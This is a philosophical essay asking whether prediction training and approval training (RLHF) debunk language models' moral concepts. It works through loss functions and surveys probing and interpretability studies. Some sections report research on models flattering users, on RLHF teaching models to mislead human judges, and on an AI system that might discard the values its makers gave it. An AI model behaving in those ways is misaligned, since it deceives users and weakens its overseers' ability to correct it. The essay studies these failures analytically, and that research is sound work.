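Because human opinion is the standard, a trained moral concept can be accurate about something real, namely human moral practice. The tracking account may even be true of such a concept, if we take the concept to track which acts people condemn, which excuses they accept and how angry they become. A model that represents this practice well will predict text better than one that does not.

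For some subjects, a model can learn the truth by learning what people think. Dale and Saad observe that nobody would try to debunk facts about etiquette, because our attitudes determine them. If a model learns from novels and newspapers that guests should wait for their host before eating, it has learnt a truth about etiquette. The same training might teach it that people think breaking a promise is wrong. But a moral realist holds that people's attitudes don't make it wrong, and the objective doesn't separately train the model on whether those attitudes are correct.

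A trained model could track the moral practice of one part of humanity and miss that of the rest. Yu and colleagues cite research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, but also research in which models' answers varied little. They report that training mostly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

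A model might also learn what a practice produces without learning how its participants correct it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model's origin in human testimony supports its output only if training preserves sensitivity to the subject matter and correction in light of it. The paper predicts that models will preserve the statistical features of a practice more consistently than information about who said something, where it came from or what counts against it. For example, a model might learn that people often called some conduct shameful, but not that many of them withdrew the charge when they learnt more.

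### Do models only express averaged attitudes?

Dogkas (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, goes further than the debunking argument applied to training. He claims that language models have no moral beliefs and cannot track objective moral truth, and that their moral statements express a "probabilistic average" of the attitudes in their training data. He calls this mechanical expressivism, after expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe facts. He supports these claims with philosophical arguments, not experiments.

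The first argument starts from Richard Boyd's moral realism. On Dogkas's reading, a moral judgement is genuine only if moral facts causally regulate the mind that makes it. He appeals to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese, and concludes that a model manipulates the word "justice" without any link to justice in the world. He infers that tracking moral truth is metaphysically impossible for a model, not just difficult.

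Dogkas's argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to morality. If it worked, it would also show that models can't track the capital of France. Tracking doesn't require understanding, since a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding anything. It doesn't require direct contact with the facts either. The model writes "Paris" because people wrote it, and they wrote it because Paris is the capital. Dogkas needs a reason to think that moral facts, unlike geographical ones, have no such influence on what people write. Street's comparison of the tracking and adaptive link accounts might supply that reason, but Searle's thought experiment can't.

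"Average" is also a poor description of what prediction training produces. Suppose that in some context 70 per cent of writers condemn an act and 30 per cent defend it. The model's average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when it gives condemnation a probability of 0.7 and defence 0.3. If it gave condemnation a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be about 1.39. So the objective rewards a model for representing the minority in proportion to its numbers, and for inferring from the context which kind of writer produced the text. Yu and colleagues cite a study consistent with this, in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the user, which a model with a single average view would not do.

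Dogkas has a stronger argument about approval training, which he says penalises outliers and pushes answers towards a safe consensus. Models may also learn very rare views badly because they see few examples of them. But both claims are about particular training methods and data, and experiments could test them, whereas he presents the loss of minority views as inherent in statistical language generation.

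Even if a model did express averaged human attitudes, it could still track moral truth. The average of many thermometer readings is usually a better guide to the temperature than one reading, provided the thermometers respond to heat. Likewise, whether averaged attitudes are a good guide to morality depends on whether human attitudes respond to moral truth, which Dogkas's description of the machine leaves open. His use of expressivism doesn't help settle this, because A. J. Ayer, on whom he draws, was explaining what people do when they voice their own disapproval, and Dogkas says the machine has none.

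### What it takes to debunk a concept

Concepts, unlike beliefs, can't be false or unjustified, so Queloz distinguishes several other things that can be wrong with them. These problems affect trained concepts in different ways.

One is failed reference. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. No such substance exists, so every belief that implies its existence is false. Joyce uses his second pill to raise this worry about Napoleon, and Queloz reads him as raising it about moral concepts such as obligation too. Queloz adds that failed reference doesn't always discredit a concept, since scientists knowingly use idealisations that match nothing in the world.

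Phlogiston also shows that a concept's usefulness for prediction is little evidence that the thing it describes exists. A model needs the concept to predict the writings of eighteenth-century chemists, so it will learn it in training. The model can also learn that phlogiston doesn't exist, because later writers say so. Writers don't agree to the same extent about whether moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, so a model can't learn the answer from them in the same way.

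A concept can also refer to something real while presupposing a falsehood. A slur, for example, picks out an actual group, but its use presupposes that members of the group deserve contempt. The model has to learn this presupposition to predict what people who use the slur will write next.

Other concepts sort things in ways that don't match the structure of the world. Nelson Goodman invented the concept "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to things examined later if they are blue. Plenty of things are grue, but the concept marks no real similarity between them. Queloz imagines children who grow up partly in virtual reality and acquire concepts that suit it better than the physical world. A model that learns only from text is in a similar position, because it learns about cruelty from descriptions, and writers do not describe a representative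 sample of what people do. If the victims of some kind of cruelty could not write and nobody wrote about them, the model may draw the boundary of the concept in the wrong place.

This third fault matters only if moral concepts are meant to match a structure that exists independently of us. Queloz doubts that they are, since he thinks such concepts mainly motivate and coordinate behaviour. Some realists disagree and think properties such as rightness are privileged parts of reality that our moral concepts are meant to match.

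Finally, a concept can serve a purpose that we reject. Queloz describes a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She may accept that judgements about who is chaste are true and justified, and still stop using the concept. This objection applies better to training than to evolution, because companies have purposes and natural selection does not. If a model's concept of harm reflects its developer's wish to avoid complaints, users need not take a view on moral realism to ask whether they share that concern.

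### Three things the argument could undermine

The transposed argument is most convincing against an inference from a useful concept to a real moral property. A realist might reason that a network which began with random numbers developed an organised concept of cruelty because the concept improved its predictions, and that the concept must therefore capture something real, namely the wrongness of cruelty. The concept probably does capture something real, but the pattern of human condemnation is enough to explain its success. A naturalist realist can reply that wrongness is a natural property, perhaps something to do with suffering, and that people condemn cruelty because they notice it. In that case wrongness would help to explain the concept, and step 3 would be false. But she would need other grounds for identifying wrongness with that property, because the model's success is equally likely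 whether or not the two are identical.

The argument is less decisive against a person who relies on a model's verdicts, because that person's justification doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that models have none, but still treats their statements as claims that can be justified or unjustified. A chatbot that says your package will arrive on Tuesday, when it has no access to the tracking data, makes an unjustified claim whether or not it has beliefs. We can likewise ask whether a chatbot's verdict that you should report a colleague is justified.

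Training alone doesn't discredit a model's moral verdict. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes this point about models' reports of their inner states. If training makes those reports suspect, then uncertainty that engineers train a model to express is suspect too, and so is the result of any other training. The paper also objects that people accept what models say about facts while dismissing what they say about themselves. If training alone discredited moral verdicts, it would also discredit the model's claims about geography. The debunker therefore needs step 2, a claim about what the training responds to.

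Šekrst asks, more usefully, whether what such a report describes helped to cause it. She concludes that a trained denial of having a mind is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. By the same reasoning, if developers could reverse a model's answer to a disputed question by reversing its raters' preferences, neither answer would be evidence about the question.

Evidence of moral skill might give us another reason to rely on models. According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Yu and colleagues cite work in which people rated models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. This counts against the idea that models merely repeat popular opinion. But the raters relied on their own moral judgement, so their ratings won't reassure a sceptic who doubts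 that human judgement responds to moral truth.

A person who asks for reasons is in a better position than one who accepts a verdict. If a model's stated reason is that reporting the colleague would break a promise, and you can see that it would, your justification comes from your own understanding of the promise, so the origin of the suggestion no longer matters. But the stated reason may not explain the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared models with Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper's hypothesis is that training to align models with human values teaches them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

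The argument could also undermine the model's own justification, but only if the model has moral beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that it may have them in an undemanding sense. Lu sets a much stricter standard, on which an AI has its own ethics only if it derives the principles it should follow, intends to act on them and revises them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu says current language models can't derive such principles because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word. That reason is weak, since predicting the next word can require reasoning. Whichever view is right, a model without moral beliefs can't have unjustified ones, and its lack of beliefs wouldn't affect the debunker's other two targets.

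### AI systems that learn where their values came from

A capable AI system could apply a debunking argument to itself. Dale and Saad discuss this as a problem for alignment, the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. A system that responds to evolutionary debunking arguments has to respond to facts about where values come from, and its own values come partly from people's efforts to shape them. It would know that these people are products of natural selection, reason imperfectly, and often influence the values of others in ways unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare the system to a person who rejects a religious or political upbringing after deciding that the teachers knew less than the pupil or had exerted undue influence.

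This comes close to the transposed argument, but Dale and Saad mainly ask what such a system would do and whether it would be safe. They doubt that engineers could keep debunking arguments from the system, because the premises are scattered throughout large bodies of text. A system that noticed that the arguments were missing might infer that its makers had hidden them because they were good. Training a system to accept some debunking arguments is also risky. It might learn to give up a bias in favour of its own group because the bias has a tribal origin, and then, for the same reason, give up the belief that friends and family matter.

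Dale and Saad recommend erring on the side of systems that change their values too little, because a wrong change could be catastrophic and a system that changes too little can be corrected later. This reasoning is about risk and would hold even if the debunking argument were sound, so it gives the system no reason to think that its values are true.

Some researchers already confront models with a crude version of the argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), some prompts tell a model that when it defends a belief it is only repeating a learned pattern. One prompt asks it to choose between trusting the anonymous texts that trained it and trusting the user. The choice is a bad one, because a reason to doubt the texts is an undercutting defeater, which should lead the model to suspend judgement or look for other evidence, not to believe the user. The paper reports that a model's position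 on the same topic can shift when the user turns a factual disagreement into a demand for trust. Such a shift looks like a response to social pressure, which an experiment on debunking would have to rule out.

Dale and Saad propose a safeguard they call a parliament of AI systems, and a way to test it. Engineers would train three copies of a model such as GPT-4 to hold different moral outlooks, for example utilitarianism, deontology and common-sense morality. They would then show the copies fabricated evidence that the human belief that premature death is bad evolved without any connection to moral truth. The copies would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament would act only if all three agreed, so a single vote against would count as success. But that vote could come from a copy that had found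 a flaw in the debunking argument or from one that had ignored it, so the test measures safety and not whether any of the copies is justified in its values.

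## Does learning to predict human text favour true moral concepts?

The second step of the transposed argument is that training rewards a moral concept for being useful, whether or not it fits moral truth. For prediction training, we can check this against the loss function, because the loss function alone determines which adjustments count as improvements.

### What the loss rewards

Engineers minimise the loss, −ln *p*, averaged over all the text. Take one kind of context, such as every passage that leads up to a verdict on a particular act. Let *q*(*w*) be the share of those passages that continue with *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the probability the model gives to *w*. The average loss in that context is the cross-entropy:

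H(*q*, *p*) = −Σ *q*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*)

Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits this into two parts:

H(*q*, *p*) = −Σ *q*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*) + Σ *q*(*w*) ln [*q*(*w*) / *p*(*w*)]

The part before the plus sign measures how unpredictable the writers are. It depends only on the text, so nothing the model learns can change it. The other part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, because ln *z* is less than *z* − 1 for every positive *z* except 1. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies exactly.

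In the earlier example, 70 per cent of writers condemned an act and 30 per cent defended it. The table gives the average loss in that example for a wider range of predictions, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Model's probability for "wrong" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

If 70 per cent of passages call an act wrong and 30 per cent defend it, the lowest average loss a model can reach is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. A model that is 99 per cent sure of "wrong" does badly because its loss is about 4.6 on each passage that defends the act. These losses are the same whether the act is wrong or permissible.

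The 0.7 that a model gives at the minimum is a forecast of what a writer will say, not 70 per cent confidence that the act is wrong. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this point about language models in general. When a model continues a plain text, its probabilities reflect how often people use each expression, so it has to split probability between "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", even though both report the same event. These probabilities match the probabilities of events only to the extent that people's writing is an unbiased record of what happens.

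The model can get its average loss below 0.61, but only by learning more about the writers. Suppose half the passages come from a forum where 95 per cent of writers condemn the act, and half from one where 45 per cent do. A model that can tell the forums apart has an average loss of about 0.20 on the first and 0.69 on the second, or 0.44 overall. Learning which forum is right about the act would not lower the loss any further.

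### Where truth can still enter

For any setting of a model's parameters, the training text alone determines the loss, so moral truth makes no further difference once the text is fixed. Philosophers of science would say that the text "screens off" moral truth from the loss. If two worlds contained the same text but different moral truths, the same training run would produce the same model in both. Realists who think moral truths are necessary will object that one of those worlds is impossible, but they can still accept that the formula for the loss has no term for moral truth.

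This screening-off claim does not debunk anything by itself, because it holds for every subject. Once we hold the text fixed, the location of Paris makes no further difference to the loss either. Similarly, once we hold fixed the light that reaches a camera, the star that sent it makes no further difference to the photograph, but the photograph is still good evidence about the star because the star produced the light. The screening-off claim does imply that truth can influence a model only by helping to explain what people write.

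Learning to predict human text clearly favours the truth on many subjects, as in the earlier example of the capital of France. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, and draws a parallel with evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe how a model could come to represent truth in general, beyond particular facts. In their data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, as they might if some writers were better informed than others. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the rest more accurately. They trained a small one-layer network on such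 data. It quickly memorised individual facts, but only much later learnt to separate true statements from false ones along a single direction in its activations, which lowered its loss. They also found support for this pattern in full-sized pretrained models.

The same mechanism would probably work differently on moral text. A writer who condemns fur farming is likely to condemn battery cages too, so moral claims cluster by outlook, and recognising a writer's outlook helps a model predict the text whether or not the outlook is correct. To pick out the true outlook, the model would need some feature of the text that distinguishes it from the others. A realist might propose that careful, well-informed writers tend to agree about morality and that their agreement is such a feature. Whether those writers are right about morality is then a question about people, which can't be settled using the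 loss function.

Moral judgements also depend on ordinary facts, and prediction training rewards accuracy about those. To predict how the characters in a story will react, a model has to represent who lied, who was hurt and who had agreed to what. Street accepted that natural selection also rewarded accuracy about ordinary facts, and debunkers of trained concepts can follow her in disputing only the step from those facts to a moral verdict. Prediction training rewards a language model for predicting the verdict that writers usually reach, whether or not it is correct.

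### An early search for a moral direction

Experiments on moral concepts inside models first tested only whether prediction training leaves any trace of moral opinion. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, an earlier model that learnt by filling in missing words in English books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and used the model to turn each question into a list of numbers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which such lists differ most. That direction accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variation, and they treated a phrase's position along it as a moral score from −1 to 1.

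To check the scores, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students and 234 people recruited online to answer the same kinds of question with yes or no. The scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online group's at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The direction was also somewhat sensitive to context, since "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4. However, the results depended heavily on the choice of verbs, which came from sets that earlier work had already sorted into positive, neutral and negative. When they chose verbs at random, the direction matched human answers only moderately or not at all.

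One mismatch is "eating meat", which scored −0.6, although the students were evenly split and the online group mostly approved. The study has to count this as an error because it uses human answers as its standard. A vegetarian might say that the model was right and most people are wrong. Noise is the likelier explanation, since "helping old people" scored only 0.1 and nearly everyone approves of that. But no correlation with human answers could reveal moral insight, because any insight that went beyond those answers would lower the correlation. Schramowski and colleagues say that such models offer no view on what is actually right or wrong.

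### The structure of moral concepts in newer models

Researchers have since moved from a single good–bad axis to several moral concepts at once. The directions that Yu and colleagues found in base models vary widely in strength. All 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation passed their test, but the threshold was low. A direction had to rank a post that people had labelled with the foundation above a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues also took each result from the layer where the separation was largest, which favours a positive finding. Their evidence that the directions influence output is stronger. In 68 of 70 cases, a model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to how far they pushed its activity along a direction.

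Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how such directions relate to one another. He trained a separate probe for each of six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, on small base models from the OLMo family. Each probe learnt to tell moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. He then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.26 for the moral foundations and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions were related but distinct. This arrangement appeared early in training, well before the probes reached full accuracy.

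Moral psychologists expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group, since they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity to form another, since they bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this division, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, crosses it. He concludes that the structure reflects corpus statistics, as the debunker would predict, but his evidence is thin. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so his test could not have reached the usual level of significance even if the expected grouping had been there. A further weakness is that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote his sentences by expanding on handwritten examples. A direct test of his conclusion would compare models trained on different text.

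### Moral content or the word "morally"?

A direction that separates moral sentences from neutral ones might respond to morality, to any judgement of conduct, or just to certain words. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two. Some pairs differed morally, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. A third group compared things or situations that involve nobody's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed this check. The researchers gave the models each pair with and without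 the word "morally".

The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, copied in one head's output from the model's run on the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They had already used an earlier set of moral examples to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect whether the judgement was moral or not. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads worked for every kind of norm, although removing them did reduce the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable actions in a standard ethics test by 37 to 39 per cent.

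Liga and colleagues also looked at features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from the model's activity. In one small model, most of the 91 features that had seemed to mark moral content were detecting the word "morally". Their average activity on moral prompts was 0.150 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.007 when it ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, adding "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

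The models did have some information about morality as such. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they ranked the human raters' answer first among five options 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing or swapping the direction that carried this information reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

The debunker can point out that the same attention heads are used to judge cruelty and bad manners. Attitudes determine what counts as good manners, so the heads can judge manners correctly without detecting anything independent of attitudes. But this doesn't prove that moral verdicts are no different from verdicts on manners. Some psychologists think people also judge both with one general capacity for norms, and a realist can say that such a capacity sometimes detects truths independent of attitudes and sometimes only conventions.

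The wording of a dilemma can also change which neurons in a model are most active. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one model 54 moral prompts and used automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Neurons with ethics-related descriptions made up about 5 per cent of the active ones in every group of prompts. The first of these appeared at a median position of 3 in versions of the trolley problem and 9 in other prompts. Changing the switching mechanism brought up different neurons, including ones for "junction" and "override". But the researchers found no difference in how high the ethics-related neurons ranked between prompts that varied the mechanism and prompts that varied the people on the tracks. The results also depended heavily on one neuron. Without its ethics label, the median position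 in the trolley prompts fell from 3 to 6 or 7.

Dasdan and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons, so they make no claim that framing caused the verdicts. In one pair of verdicts, the model recommended diverting the trolley to save five homeless people at the cost of one wealthy person, but not to save five wealthy people at the cost of one homeless person. It may have been giving weight to disadvantage, or repeating the way people write about rich and poor. The difference might also be chance, since there was only one response to each prompt.

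### "Is wrong" and "people call this wrong"

Prediction training could give a model a feature for "this is wrong", a feature for "people call this wrong", or both. The two would be active in nearly all the same places in ordinary text. To separate them, researchers need cases where opinion differs from the truth, and the history of science has many.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such cases to test whether a model that plays a historical figure also comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then tested two kinds of falsehood: claims that people of the period accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They prompted or trained models to play 15 characters. In their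 main model, Llama 3.3 70B, training on 300 in-character answers moved the probe scores of the period's false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one. The model spoke convincingly as Darwin but still represented the aether claim as false.

They also trained a probe to separate claims that people of the period accepted from claims they rejected. The probe's direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the model seems to represent "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true". This is evidence against the idea that models contain only a record of who says what.

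It is less clear what the truth direction tracks. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such probes may track coherence or likelihood. Modern writers have also rejected every old belief in the test, so a feature that tracked what informed people accept today would give the same results. Training can also move the truth direction without any new evidence. When the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, the models came to represent denials of historical atrocities as closer to true, by 0.28 on the same scale.

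A moral version of the experiment would use claims that most writers of some period accepted and most writers now reject, such as the claim that slavery is permissible. If the probe marked this claim as false, the result would show that the model distinguishes past opinion from present opinion, but not that present opinion is correct, even though most of us are sure it is correct about slavery.

Behaviour gives weaker evidence of the same distinction. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of many statements and whether most people would agree. The two answers differed in about 10 per cent of cases, and aphorisms were among the statements where they differed most often. So models do not simply equate the two questions. But people often hold opinions they know are unpopular, and a good predictor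 of human text would reproduce that pattern too.

A better experiment would combine the historical comparison with Liga and colleagues' controls. Researchers could write short scenarios that change the reported opinion but keep the act the same, for example a village where everyone approves of abandoning newborn twins and one where everyone is appalled, along with matched scenarios that change the act but keep the opinion the same. They would leave out words like "wrong", have people check the scenarios, and find the relevant directions on one set of scenarios before testing them on another. They would then remove the direction for reported disapproval and check whether the model's own verdict changed. If the verdict disappeared, the model's concept would be something like "people call this wrong". If it survived and depended on what happened to the twins, the concept would not reduce to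 the opinions in the scenario.

Surviving this test would not show that the model tracks moral truth, because the verdict might still follow prevailing opinion in the training text. In science, researchers can distinguish the two by using popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which astronauts can check. For a moral claim, there is no check that realists and debunkers would both accept as independent of opinion. Naturalist realists may propose one, such as the amount of suffering an act causes, but debunkers will ask why that is the standard of wrongness.

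### The strength of the argument from prediction

The argument from prediction is a strong objection to treating a model's low loss as evidence that its moral concepts are true, because the loss is the same whether the writers of its training text are right or wrong. Someone who already knew everything people had written about cruelty would learn nothing more about its wrongness from finding a concept of cruelty in a model. Readers who know less may learn something, because the model can combine patterns from more text than anyone could read. But this evidence is second-hand and can't be better than the writing it came from.

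The argument is a much weaker reason to distrust the concepts themselves. Prediction training does not reward pleasing anyone, and its ideal result is an accurate copy of what people write in each context. If writers condemn cruelty partly because they recognise that it is wrong, their recognition helps to explain the text, and a model that learns from the text benefits from that recognition. Training rewards a concept for predicting people, which establishes step 2 of the transposed argument but only part of step 3. Whether moral truth helps to explain the concept depends on why people wrote what they did.

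## Does training on human approval distort moral concepts more than prediction does?

Approval training starts with the model of human writing that prediction training produces, and alters it. Raters may like an answer because it is right, tactful or what they hoped to hear, but the reward is a single number that does not distinguish these reasons. Approval training can also exaggerate a preference that prediction training would only reproduce.

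### How a preference becomes a reward

Engineers call the network that learns to predict raters' choices the reward model. It gives each answer a number *r*, and engineers fit it so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a larger gap in reward makes the preference more lopsided. If raters choose an agreeable answer over a blunter one in 65 per cent of comparisons, the agreeable answer's reward must be higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62.

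When engineers adjust the language model to earn more reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a model that only maximised reward would end up exploiting the reward model's errors. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the result (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback). At the optimum, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to

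original probability × exp(*r* / β)

Training therefore multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(gap / β). If the original model was equally likely to give the agreeable answer and the blunt one, and β is 0.2, the new odds are exp(0.62 / 0.2), or about 22 to 1. The table gives the odds for other values of β, with the same raters and even starting odds.

| β | Odds in favour of the agreeable answer | Its probability |
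|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 22 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 488 to 1 | 99.8% |

When β is 1, the model gives the agreeable answer as often as raters preferred it. When β is lower, the model gives that answer more often than raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues point out that without the penalty, a preference of 51 per cent to 49 would be enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

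The result also depends on the original model's odds. If it already favoured the agreeable answer by 4 to 1, training with β at 1 raises the odds to 7.4 to 1, although raters favoured that answer by less than 2 to 1. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the original model's probabilities of preferring one answer to another were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more evenly spread. The exaggeration comes from the usual training method, and a version they designed to reward varied answers reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure.

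These formulas describe an optimum that real training only approaches, but they show which way training pushes a model. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of writers condemn an act and 30 per cent defend it, and a model trained only on prediction copies these proportions. If a user who committed the act asks about it, raters prefer the reassuring answer 65 per cent of the time, and β is 0.2, the probability that the model defends the act rises from 0.30 to about 0.90. If another user suffered the act, and raters prefer the answer that takes her side 65 per cent of the time, the probability that the model condemns it rises from 0.70 to about 0.98. The model will therefore usually give the two users opposite verdicts on the same act.

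Approval training has less effect where the original model almost always gave the same answer. If only 1 in 10,000 of its answers defended some act, the same reward would raise this to about 22 in 10,000. Approval training should therefore change answers most on moral questions on which writers disagree, and least on questions such as whether torture for fun is wrong.

### Flattery and persuasion

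Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

A year later, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a different failure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge a model's answers under time pressure, before and after approval training. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The raters were trying to reward correct answers, so the failure did not depend on their liking flattery.

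Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the training makes sycophancy worse exactly when, among the original model's answers, exp(*r* / β) is higher on average for those that endorse the user's mistake than for those that correct it. For a small amount of training, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

They tested this on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing among more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions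 where the reward favoured endorsement and less on the others. A model that had gone through full approval training was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

So optimisation also amplifies honesty where raters reward it. But the test needed questions with known answers, so that it was clear which responses counted as corrections. Nobody can run the same test on a disputed moral question without first deciding who is right.

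Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem may be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because they may share the mistake. This seems especially plausible for moral advice. For example, someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother is a poor judge of which answer is fairest to him.

### Models before and after further training

If approval training distorts moral concepts, a model's moral concepts should differ before and after it. But many comparisons can't isolate the effect of approval training, because engineers usually do supervised fine-tuning first. This stage trains the model to predict example answers to questions and instructions, using the same kind of loss as prediction training.

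Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the two stages separately. At many points in training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects. Training one Llama model on a collection of chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability reached roughly its final level within the first 9 per cent of that training.

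Training on a standard set of preferences then did less. Under the method closest to the formula above, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which understates the last one. Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values, so the choice between them contains little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference training did reshape the models' values, in ways that depended on the algorithm. This is what the formula predicts, since it shifts probability between answers only when their rewards differ.

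This evidence counts against attributing all of a chatbot's moral habits to approval training, but approval training may still have contributed indirectly. The chatbot conversations included answers from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that had gone through approval training. Bhatia and colleagues think the other models became neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. A model can thus pick up the effects of approval training by predicting text from a model that has had it.

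Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals, then trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness or programming. On 30 English test questions about animals, the model scored 60.2 per cent before the further training, 35.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness, and 65.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on programming. The researchers also trained other copies against reward models. On a larger multilingual test, those copies scored 15.4 per cent after helpfulness training and 30.3 per cent after programming training.

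Approval can't explain the fine-tuning result, since that stage involved no reward. The result for the reward-trained copies is more relevant, but the two copies differed in both reward model and subject matter, so either could explain the gap. The researchers belong to an organisation that promotes compassion for animals in AI, and their test treats such compassion as the correct outcome. Their explanation is still plausible. Instructions to raters rarely mention animals and users rarely ask about them, so raters have few chances to reward concern for animals, and training for helpfulness can erode it.

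Another way to test the influence of approval is to change the raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared models trained on feedback from different groups. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences are small, and a difference in one quality did not carry over to the other. But they show that raters' preferences measurably affect the model, and at least some of the differences between groups presumably reflect taste rather than moral insight.

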